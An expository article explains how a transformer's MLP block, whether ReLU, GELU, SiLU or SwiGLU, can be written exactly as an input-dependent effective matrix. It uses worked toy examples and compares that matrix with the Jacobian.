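# The transformer MLP block as an input-dependent linear map

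## What an MLP block computes

A transformer, the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models, is a stack of layers that each contain two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, often called the feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

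MLP blocks hold most of a typical model's parameters, and researchers have found them harder to analyse than attention, partly because of the nonlinear function in the middle. Linear algebra has many tools for decomposing a matrix, but few of them work when a nonlinear function sits between two matrices. Yet for any single input, the block's output equals one matrix times that input, plus a constant if the layer has biases. The matrix changes from input to input, so it is not obvious how much we can learn from it.

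### A transformer layer

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. From then on it keeps one vector per token position and updates that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier blocks have added at that position. No block overwrites the stream; a later block can remove something only by adding its negative. If x is the stream at one position, a layer makes two updates:

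x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer in this form and omit the normalization step for simplicity.

For each position, the attention block computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. It multiplies a vector from each of these positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. To get the weights, it takes dot products between a vector at the current position and a vector at each of these positions, then applies the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced this design for machine translation and ran eight such "heads" in parallel in every attention block. Its MLP applies the same learned function to each position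 separately, so one can study the block as a function that takes a single vector of d numbers, which already includes whatever the context contributes, and returns another.

Current models rescale the residual stream before each block, whereas the original transformer normalized after each block, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The common form today, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The constants can be folded into the next matrix, but the division is not linear, because the divisor depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues treat the older LayerNorm in the same way, as a fixed map times one variable scalar. In the formulas below, x is the vector after normalization, so a matrix that describes the MLP acts on the normalized vector. A description that starts from the residual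 stream itself has to account for the scalar too.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the residual vector has 4,096 coordinates and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Because the unembedding is linear, the logits split into contributions from each block's output, up to the final rescaling. This gives researchers a practical reason to want MLP outputs in linear form as well.

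### The plain MLP

The MLP of the original transformer has the form

y = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x and y have d coordinates. W_in has m rows and d columns, so W_in x + b_in has m coordinates, one for each hidden unit. The activation function φ acts on each coordinate separately. W_out has d rows and m columns, so it maps the result back to the d dimensions of the residual stream. The biases b_in and b_out are constant vectors learned in training, and many recent models omit them.

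Each hidden unit has input weights, which are a row of W_in, and output weights, which are the matching column of W_out. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as this pair of weight vectors. The unit's linear value is the dot product of its input weights with x, plus a bias. The block applies φ to this value, multiplies the output weights by the result, and sums over all units. The output is therefore a combination of the same m output weight vectors (plus b_out) for every input, and only the coefficients depend on x.

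Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512 and m = 2,048, and the fourfold widening became a convention. This is why the literature often says that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Across all its heads, an attention block has four matrices with d² entries each, or 4d² in total. An MLP with m = 4d has two matrices with 4d² entries each, or 8d², which is two thirds of the combined 12d². This count excludes the embeddings.

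Three activation functions matter most:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z

SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

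ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and is straight on either side. The other two are smooth and dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average outcome of a random process that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero.

SiLU is also called Swish, though strictly it is the β = 1 case of the family Swish_β(z) = z σ(βz). At β = 0, Swish_β is the linear function z/2. At β = 1.702, it is an approximation to GELU that Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend, and as β grows, it approaches ReLU. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) uses both ends of this range to relate simpler theoretical models to the layers used in language models.

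### The gated MLP

Most recent models have a different block, with two input matrices instead of one:

y = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so (2, 3) ⊙ (5, 10) = (10, 30). Each hidden unit now has two rows of input weights, and the product of two numbers, one from each row, scales its output weights in the sum. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) adapted this version, called SwiGLU, and others from an older gated layer. Replacing SiLU with GELU gives GeGLU. Removing the activation function gives a bilinear layer, y = W_out (W_gate x ⊙ W_up x), in which every output coordinate is a quadratic function of x.

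A third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third. At d = 768 the plain block had 3,072 hidden units and the gated one 2,048, which gives both about 4.7 million weights. In the longest pre-training run, SwiGLU reached a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the plain ReLU block. That gap is about four times the largest run-to-run standard deviation in Shazeer's shorter runs. The bilinear layer has no activation function but reached 1.648, also beating plain ReLU, GELU and Swish, so the multiplication by itself evidently supplies useful nonlinearity. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains.

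SwiGLU has since become the default. *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated variant in modern language models, citing Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Earlier models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used the plain GELU block. Google's Gemma models and T5 v1.1 use GeGLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026).

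ReLU is also still used in squared form, max(0, z)², in the Nemotron-3 architecture, according to *Training nGPT* (2026). *Training nGPT* found that in nGPT, a transformer variant, SwiGLU lowered the training loss by about 1% compared with squared ReLU at the larger scales, but ran up to 5% slower. It recommended SwiGLU as the baseline for nGPT, so squared ReLU seems to be an alternative to SwiGLU rather than its replacement.

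The ratio of hidden width to d varies across models and is not always the traditional four. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 2 to 4. Qwen3 8B is within that range at 3, with 12,288 hidden units for 4,096 coordinates, but Qwen 2.5 7B is well above it at 5.3, with 18,944 for 3,584.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the block contains a large set of MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, each only 768 units wide, and runs eight of them for each token. Each expert is still an MLP of the kind described above, but the choice of experts also depends on the input.

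### Some linear algebra

A function f from vectors to vectors is linear if f(x + x′) = f(x) + f(x′) and f(cx) = c f(x) for all vectors x and x′ and every number c. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, and every linear function between finite-dimensional spaces is multiplication by some matrix. For instance, the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₁) is multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 0). An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The function 2z + 3 is affine but not linear, because doubling z does not double the result.

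A diagonal matrix has zeros off its main diagonal, so it rescales each coordinate separately. The diagonal matrix with entries 3, 0 and 0.5 triples the first coordinate, sets the second to zero and halves the third.

A rank-one matrix is the product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), the matrix has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). It maps any x to (3x₁ + 4x₂)(1, 2), so all its outputs lie along one line. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, which is also the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 0) has rank two.

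The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one and the positive number σ, the singular value, is the strength of the piece. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) has one piece of strength 2, which carries the second input coordinate to the first output coordinate, and one of strength 1, which carries the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. Keeping only the k strongest pieces of a matrix gives its closest rank-k approximation, so the SVD is a standard way to check whether a large matrix is doing something simple.

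The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives there. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes a little. For example, the Jacobian of the function (x₁x₂, x₁²) has rows (x₂, x₁) and (2x₁, 0). At the point (1, 3), these rows are (3, 1) and (2, 0). The Jacobian of a linear function is the function's matrix at every point.

### What happens without the activation function

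Delete φ from the plain MLP and the formula multiplies out:

y = W_out (W_in x + b_in) + b_out = (W_out W_in) x + (W_out b_in + b_out)

The two matrices have become one, with d rows and d columns, and the two biases have become one constant, so the extra width is wasted. For the original transformer's sizes, about 2.1 million weights would compute a map that needs only 262,144. The same holds for any chain of such layers, because a composition of affine functions is affine. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why activation functions are nonlinear. A gated MLP without its SiLU becomes the bilinear layer, which does not collapse in this way because the multiplication remains.

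A toy layer with two coordinates, three hidden units and no biases illustrates the role of φ. Let W_in have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and W_out have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Without φ, the layer multiplies its input by W_out W_in, which is the matrix from before, with rows (2, −1) and (1, 0).

Putting ReLU back changes the output for some inputs but not others. For the input (2, 1), the hidden units have the linear values 2, 1 and 1. All are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is (3, 2), the same as with the merged matrix. For the input (1, 2), the linear values are 1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the last to zero, so the output is (1, 2), whereas the merged matrix would have given (0, 1). The layer as a whole is not linear, because the two outputs add up to (4, 4) but the layer maps the sum of the two inputs, (3, 3), to (3, 3).

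Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of attention heads in much this way, holding the attention weights at their observed values, and wrote that the activation function rules out the same step for MLPs. This is right for the function as a whole, but the toy layer did act as one matrix on (2, 1) and as another, the identity, on (1, 2). GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU layers can also act as a matrix on each input, because each activation function multiplies a hidden unit's linear value by a gate, a factor that depends on the input. Since the matrix changes with the input, there is still the question of what finding it tells us about the layer.

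## Writing each activation function as a gate

An activation function turns one number into another. For any linear value z other than zero, we can divide the output by the input and call the quotient the gate:

d = φ(z)/z, so that φ(z) = d z

Applying φ now means multiplying z by a number that depends on z. Doing this for every hidden unit gives a matrix for the whole layer.

### ReLU layers

We can write ReLU(z) = 1[z > 0] z, where the gate 1[z > 0] is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At z = 0 the gate is usually set to 0, though setting it to 1 would also give an output of zero.

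Put the gates of all m hidden units for the input x on the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix D(x), the gate matrix. Multiplying the vector of linear values by D(x) keeps the positive ones and sets the rest to zero, which is what ReLU does. So the plain MLP becomes

y = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

y = W_out D(x) (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

y = [W_out D(x) W_in] x + [W_out D(x) b_in + b_out]

The first bracket is the effective matrix A(x), and the second is the effective bias. These steps are exact. A(x) differs from W_out W_in, the matrix the layer would have without its activation function, only by the D(x) in the middle. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains that where a unit is off, the layer behaves as though that unit's row of the weight matrix were zero.

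The effective bias also changes with the input, because an off unit's bias drops out along with its weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) appends a 1 to the input vector and adds the biases to the weight matrix as an extra column, so there is only one object to track. In a ReLU layer, the effective bias then becomes an extra last column of the effective matrix. In a model without biases, A(x) x is the whole output.

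This example uses the earlier toy layer with one sign changed in W_out. W_in has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), W_out has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and there are no biases.

For x = (2, 1), the linear values are 2, 1 and 1. All three gates are 1, so A(x) is W_out W_in, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The output is (2·2 − 1·1, −1·2 + 2·1) = (3, 0). Applying the layer directly gives the same output, because ReLU leaves (2, 1, 1) unchanged and W_out maps it to (2 + 1, 1 − 1) = (3, 0).

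For x = (1, 2), the linear values are 1, 2 and −1. The third gate is 0, so A(x) is the identity matrix and the output is (1, 2). The matrix from the first input would have given (0, 3), so reusing the gate values from one input can give the wrong output for another.

If the third unit now has a bias of 2, its linear value at (1, 2) rises from −1 to 1 and its gate switches on. A(x) again has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the effective bias is 2 times the unit's output weights, or (2, −2). The output is (0, 3) + (2, −2) = (2, 1). The unit's bias changed both the effective bias and the matrix, because biases help determine which gates are on.

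### One rank-one matrix per hidden unit

Since D(x) is diagonal, the product W_out D(x) W_in splits into one term for each hidden unit. Let w_j be the input weights of unit j, v_j its output weights and d_j(x) its gate. Then

A(x) = d₁(x) v₁w₁ᵀ + d₂(x) v₂w₂ᵀ + … + d_m(x) v_m w_mᵀ

Each v_j w_jᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of x with one direction and writes the result along another.

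Interpretability papers often write the MLP output as a sum of output weight vectors scaled by activations. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, uses this form, and so does *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) for its interventions on single units. This form shows the direction each unit writes to, but each activation is a single number, the product of the gate and the linear value. Separating the two recovers the direction the unit reads from, so the sum of vectors becomes a sum of matrices applied to the input.

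In the toy layer, the first unit's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the second's has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the third's has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So for any gates whatsoever, A has rows

(d₁ + d₃, −d₃) and (−d₃, d₂ + d₃)

The input (−1, −2) switches on only the third unit, so A(x) has rank one and the output is (1, −1). The input (−2, −1) switches on no units, so A(x) is the zero matrix.

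The rank of A(x) cannot exceed the number of units with nonzero gates. The original transformer had 2,048 ReLU units per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. If fewer than 512 of those units were active, moving the input in some directions would not change the output as long as the gates stayed fixed.

In the expansion of A(x), the weights determine all m rank-one matrices, and the input only sets their coefficients. An effective matrix for Qwen3 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, but once the weights are fixed, 12,288 gates determine all of them. Explaining the matrix therefore requires explaining why the gates take the values they do, and the matrix doesn't contain that explanation. In a plain MLP, finding the gates requires computing W_in x first, which is already half the layer's computation.

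### GELU and SiLU

The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU are already defined as z times a gate. The gate is Φ(z), the normal distribution function, for GELU and σ(z), the logistic function, for SiLU. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, notes that the two differ only in this choice of distribution function. The formulas for A(x) and the effective bias stay the same, but the diagonal of D(x) contains fractions instead of zeros and ones.

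| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU gate | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 1 | 1 |
| GELU gate | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| SiLU gate | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

At z = 0 the quotient φ(z)/z is 0/0. The gates for GELU and SiLU both approach 0.5 from either side, so 0.5 is the natural value, though the output is zero whatever we choose. Writing an activation function as a gate requires φ(0) = 0, which is true of ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The logistic function can't be used as φ because σ(0) = 0.5, so σ(z)/z is unbounded near zero.

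For negative z, the gate is small but still positive, so the unit adds a small negative multiple of its output weights, and the GELU and SiLU curves dip below zero. SiLU's lowest point is about −0.28, near z = −1.28 (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*). The gate itself rises steadily from 0 to 1. GELU's gate is closer to a switch than SiLU's. At z = −3, GELU's gate is nearly closed, while a SiLU unit still passes about 5% of its linear value.

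Hendrycks and Gimpel use the word "gate" only for ReLU, which they describe as gating its input by sign, while GELU weights its input by value. Using "gate" for both is convenient, but a smooth gate is never fully open or shut.

With SiLU in the toy layer, the gates at (2, 1) are σ(2) = 0.881, σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(1) = 0.731. Putting these into the general form gives

A(x) ≈ rows (1.61, −0.73) and (−0.73, 1.46)

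and an output of about (2.49, 0). All three units are on in the ReLU sense, but none of them passes its full value.

At (1, 2) the third unit has the linear value −1, so its gate is σ(−1) ≈ 0.269, whereas ReLU's gate is 0. The rows of A(x) are about (1.00, −0.27) and (−0.27, 1.15), and the entry 1.00 is exact because σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1. The output is about (0.46, 2.03), compared with (1, 2) under ReLU. The third unit, which ReLU removed, accounts for much of the change in the first coordinate.

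In practice one has to use the formula that the model uses. Besides the approximation z σ(1.702z), Hendrycks and Gimpel give one with the hyperbolic tangent, whose gate is

½ (1 + tanh[√(2/π) (z + 0.044715 z³)])

At z = 1, the exact gate is 0.8413, the tanh version 0.8412 and the logistic version 0.8458. These differences are small, but a matrix built from the wrong version does not reproduce the layer's output exactly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the tanh version for Google's Gemma 3, but its appendix prints the constant as 0.44715 instead of 0.044715, evidently a misprint. The printed value would give a gate of 0.91 at z = 1.

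### Smooth gates as averages of switches

The random process behind GELU combines two older ideas. Dropout, a training technique, sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero regardless of their inputs. ReLU also multiplies each unit's input by zero or one, but the input's sign determines which. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the choice between zero and one random but made the probability of one, Φ(z), depend on the unit's input z. They chose the normal distribution because the inputs to hidden units tend to be roughly normal, especially with batch normalization, a technique that standardizes them during training. A unit with z = 1 is multiplied by one about 84% of the time, because about 84% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below 1.

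Networks trained with this random mask and no other nonlinearity were competitive on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. An on-off gate whose probability of being on depends on the input can evidently supply the nonlinearity by itself. But a network with random gates gives different outputs for the same input on different runs, so GELU uses the gate's average output instead.

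Multiplication by W_out is linear, so averaging the gates before multiplying gives the same result as averaging afterward. The effective matrix of a GELU layer is therefore a weighted average of the ReLU-style matrices W_out M W_in, over all diagonal matrices M of zeros and ones. The toy layer has eight such matrices. A layer with 2,048 hidden units has 2^2048, but we can compute the average using only the 2,048 gates.

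Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried SiLU in their GELU paper and found it worse than GELU, though usually better than ReLU. Elfwing and colleagues derived it from restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network whose hidden units are randomly on or off. Each unit is on with probability σ(z), and z σ(z) is its average contribution to the quantity they used to estimate the value of a game position.

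Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, derived SiLU from ReLU directly. They treat a ReLU unit as a choice between two affine functions of the input, the constant 0 and the linear value z. ReLU picks the larger. Suppose we instead give each option a probability with a softmax over the two values. The probability of the second option is

e^z / (e^0 + e^z) = σ(z)

and the average of the two options under these probabilities is z σ(z). Under their model of the inputs, a mixture of Gaussian clusters, σ(z) is the probability that the input belongs on the unit's "on" side. They also introduce a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the choice favours the larger option. Varying it from 0 to 1 covers the Swish family, with SiLU at 0.5.

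On this view, a smooth gate's value reflects how far the input is from the boundary between on and off, which a ReLU gate's value does not. A ReLU gate is 1 at both z = 0.01 and z = 10, while the SiLU gate is 0.5025 at the first and 0.99995 at the second. Black and colleagues use this derivation to extend their account of ReLU networks to GELU and Swish. In the extended account, the affine map at a given input is an average of all the on-off maps, weighted by probability.

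The probabilities come from the assumptions in each derivation, though. A trained GELU model draws no random numbers, and the linear values of its hidden units need not follow a standard normal distribution. A gate of 0.84 multiplies a unit's linear value by 0.84 and shouldn't be read as an 84% probability that a feature is present.

### Gated MLPs

SwiGLU needs less work, because its formula already contains a multiplication:

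y = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Take SiLU(W_gate x) as the gates and put them on the diagonal of D(x). Then

y = W_out D(x) W_up x, and A(x) = W_out D(x) W_up

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of Golden's paper, handles SwiGLU by holding the SiLU output at its value for the given input, which leaves the other projection as a linear function of x. This matches the four current models with gated MLPs that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. In all four, the up projection is linear and only the gate projection goes through the nonlinearity. One could instead freeze W_up x and treat the gate side as the variable, which gives a different matrix with the same output.

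The rank-one expansion still holds, with the rows of W_up as the input directions, but the gates behave differently from those of a plain MLP. SiLU has no upper limit, so a gate can be far greater than 1 and amplify its unit. A gate can also be negative, down to about −0.28, which reverses the sign of the unit's contribution. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so doubling x roughly doubles the gate and therefore the unit's contribution to A(x).

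In a SwiGLU layer, the gate and the value it multiplies also come from different weights. In a plain GELU layer, the gate is below one half exactly when the linear value is negative, so negative values always shrink by at least half. A SwiGLU unit with an up value of −3 can have a gate of 4 and contribute −12 times its output weights.

To see this in the toy layer, keep W_out, use the old W_in as W_gate, and let W_up have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At x = (2, 1) the gates are SiLU(2) = 1.762, SiLU(1) = 0.731 and SiLU(1) = 0.731. The effective matrix is

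A(x) ≈ rows (2.49, 0.73) and (−0.73, 0)

and the output is about (5.72, −1.46). As a check, the up values are 2, 1 and 3, so the hidden layer is about (3.52, 0.73, 2.19), which W_out maps to (3.52 + 2.19, 0.73 − 2.19). The bottom-right entry of A(x) is zero because the second and third units have equal gates and opposite effects there.

At x = (1, 2), the third gate is SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.27. The matrix has rows of about (0.46, −0.27) and (0.27, 2.03), and the output is about (−0.08, 4.33). The third unit's up value is 3, as it was at (2, 1), but the unit's contribution has changed sign because its gate is now negative.

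| Layer | Gate | Range of the gate | Effective matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1[z > 0] | 0 or 1 | W_out D(x) W_in |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 and up | W_out D(x) W_in |
| GELU | Φ(z) | between 0 and 1 | W_out D(x) W_in |
| SiLU | σ(z) | between 0 and 1 | W_out D(x) W_in |
| GLU | σ(g) | between 0 and 1 | W_out D(x) W_up |
| GeGLU | GELU(g) | about −0.17 and up | W_out D(x) W_up |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g) | about −0.28 and up | W_out D(x) W_up |
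| Bilinear | g | any number | W_out D(x) W_up |

In the table, z is a unit's linear value in a plain MLP, and g is its value from W_gate in a gated MLP. The GLU row describes the original gated linear unit.

### Where gated units came from

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit before the transformer existed. Most strong language models at the time were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process text one word at a time and use gates between 0 and 1 to control what a memory cell takes in, keeps and passes on. Dauphin and colleagues replaced the recurrence with convolutions, which apply the same weights to every short window of words, and kept only the gate on the output. Each layer computed

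(X ∗ W + b) ⊗ σ(X ∗ V + c)

where ∗ is convolution. One projection of the input stays linear, and the other goes through the logistic function to produce the gates.

They left the first projection linear to make deep networks easier to train. Training adjusts weights by passing derivatives backwards through the layers, and an LSTM-style gate puts a tanh around the first projection too. Every term of that layer's derivative then contains the slope of either tanh or σ. These slopes are usually well below 1, so the signal shrinks as layers pile up. For a linear value a and gate input g, the gated linear unit instead has

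change in a σ(g) = σ(g) × (change in a) + a σ′(g) × (change in g)

The first term contains the gate but not its slope, so an open gate passes the gradient back almost undiminished. Freezing the gate leaves only this term. The linear path was included because it helped with training, and it also makes the effective matrix easy to write down in today's models.

In Dauphin and colleagues' experiments, the gated linear unit reached a lower perplexity than the tanh version and converged faster. On the Google Billion Word benchmark, their network reached a perplexity of 38.1, compared with 39.8 for a comparable LSTM. Each model was trained on a single GPU.

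If the two projections in a gated linear unit are equal, the unit computes z σ(z), so a plain SiLU layer is a gated linear unit with shared weights. Dauphin and colleagues suggested dropping the logistic function, and they credited the resulting bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

Shazeer adapted the gated linear unit, an older layer, for the transformer's MLP. The ranges in the table are relevant to Shazeer's comparison of the original gate with four variants. In the longest training run, the original gate, confined between 0 and 1, had a log-perplexity of 1.663. All four variants, whose gates are unbounded, did better, with GeGLU the best at 1.633. The original gate also came last in the shorter runs. These results come from one model size and one task, but they suggest that a good gate does more than switch a unit on and off. In SwiGLU, the gate looks more like a second measurement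 of the input, which the layer multiplies by the first.

### Normalization

So far x has been the vector after normalization. To get a matrix that acts on the residual stream itself, we have to freeze one more number. Let r be the residual vector, s(r) its root mean square, and Γ the diagonal matrix of learned constants. RMSNorm computes

x = Γ r / s(r)

With s(r) held at its observed value, this is multiplication by the matrix Γ/s(r). The MLP output of a model without biases is then

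y = [A(x) Γ / s(r)] r

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, which is a linear operation that we can write as a matrix C. It then divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the learned constants and adds a learned vector β. The matrix for the residual stream becomes A(x) Γ C / s(r), where s(r) is now the standard deviation, and the effective bias gains the term A(x) β.

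Suppose that (2, 1) in the toy example is the residual vector and the learned constants are 1. Its root mean square is √2.5, or about 1.58, so the MLP receives about (1.26, 0.63). With ReLU the gates stay the same, because dividing by a positive number changes no signs, and the matrix is the earlier one divided by 1.58. With SiLU the gates also fall, to about 0.78, 0.65 and 0.65, and the matrix for the residual stream has rows (0.91, −0.41) and (−0.41, 0.83).

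Doubling r doubles s(r) and leaves x unchanged, if we ignore the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The gates therefore depend only on the direction of the residual vector. The output y also stays the same, so the matrix from r to y must halve.

Software for training neural networks can compute the effective matrix of a real model by automatic differentiation. Following work by Mohan and colleagues on image-denoising networks, Golden marks the gates and the normalization scale as constants, then differentiates the output with respect to the input. Everything that still varies is linear, so the derivative is the effective matrix. If these were not marked as constants, the software would differentiate the gates too, and for a smooth activation function it would generally return a different matrix.

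## Why the effective matrix is not the derivative, and not unique

Golden titled the first version of the paper on whole models *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, but in a later version described the models as "pointwise" linear. The new word is more accurate because "locally linear" can refer to three different properties of a layer.

A ReLU layer is exactly affine throughout a region. One matrix and one constant give its output for x and for every other input with the same activation pattern. With GELU, SiLU or SwiGLU, we only get equality at a point: the matrix with its gates frozen at x gives the exact output for x, but generally not for the inputs around it. Golden already said this in the first version, despite the title. Finally, any differentiable layer f has a first-order approximation near x,

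f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ

where δ is a small change in the input and J(x) is the Jacobian. This is what "linearization" usually means in calculus.

### The derivative of a plain MLP

Write a hidden unit's activation as φ(z) = d(z) z, where d(z) is the gate. By the product rule, its slope is

φ′(z) = d(z) + z d′(z)

The second term is there because the gate moves when z does. If S(x) is the diagonal matrix of all the slopes, the chain rule gives

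J(x) = W_out S(x) W_in, whereas A(x) = W_out D(x) W_in

Both are sums of the same rank-one matrices, one per hidden unit, with different coefficients.

ReLU's gate is constant on either side of zero, so d′(z) = 0 and the slope equals the gate. Inside a linear region, the Jacobian is therefore A(x). This is true with biases as well, because the effective bias is constant there and differentiation removes it. For smooth activations the two matrices differ:

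| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU gate | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| GELU slope | −0.012 | −0.083 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.012 |
| SiLU gate | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| SiLU slope | −0.088 | 0.072 | 0.5 | 0.928 | 1.088 |

The gate and the slope can even have opposite signs. A SiLU unit at z = −3 has a small positive coefficient in A(x), but its coefficient in the Jacobian is negative because raising z slightly makes its activation more negative.

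In the toy layer with SiLU, the slopes at x = (2, 1) are about 1.091, 0.928 and 0.928, which gives

J(x) ≈ rows (2.02, −0.93) and (−0.93, 1.86)

This matrix sends x to about (3.11, 0). The true output is about (2.49, 0), which A(x) reproduces exactly.

The Jacobian predicts changes in the output better than A(x) does. If the input moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the output changes by about (0.204, −0.094). The Jacobian predicts (0.202, −0.093), while A(x) predicts (0.161, −0.073), which is about a fifth too small. But to get the output from the Jacobian times the input, we would have to add a constant of about (−0.62, 0), even though the layer has no biases.

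### The derivative of a gated MLP

In a gated MLP, let g = W_gate x and u = W_up x, so that y = W_out (φ(g) ⊙ u). Both factors change with x, and the Jacobian has a term for each:

J(x) = W_out diag(φ(g)) W_up + W_out diag(u ⊙ φ′(g)) W_gate

Here diag(…) is the diagonal matrix with the given entries. The first term is A(x), and the second arises because the gates change with x. Dauphin and colleagues called the first term of their gated linear unit's gradient a "multiplicative skip connection".

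In a plain MLP, freezing the gates changes how much each unit contributes but not its input direction. In a gated MLP, it also changes the direction, because each unit's term in the Jacobian uses an x-dependent mixture of its two rows of input weights, while its term in A(x) uses only the row from W_up. For the SwiGLU example at (2, 1), the Jacobian has rows of about (7.46, −2.05) and (−3.51, 3.71). Multiplying it by x gives about (12.86, −3.32), more than twice the true output of (5.72, −1.46).

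For a bilinear layer without biases, the factor is exactly two. There φ(g) = g and φ′(g) = 1, so

J(x) x = W_out (g ⊙ u) + W_out (u ⊙ g) = 2y

Each term gives the whole output by itself, so each is a valid effective matrix, and so is ½J(x), their average. Removing SiLU from the example gives three matrices for x = (2, 1):

- gate branch frozen: rows (3, 1) and (−1, 0)
- up branch frozen: rows (5, −3) and (−3, 4)
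- half the Jacobian: rows (4, −1) and (−2, 2)

All three matrices map (2, 1) to (7, −2). Swapping W_gate and W_up leaves a bilinear layer's output unchanged, but of the three matrices, only the Jacobian divided by 2 stays the same.

The factor of two comes from how the layer scales. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number c multiplies the output by c^k. Differentiating f(cx) = c^k f(x) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives Euler's theorem:

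J(x) x = k f(x)

A bias-free ReLU layer has k = 1, so its Jacobian, applied to the input, reproduces its output. Mohan and colleagues relied on this in their image-denoising networks. Bilinear and squared-ReLU layers have k = 2. GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU layers have no fixed k. Golden similarly explains that a language model's ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce its output because the model does not scale with k = 1.

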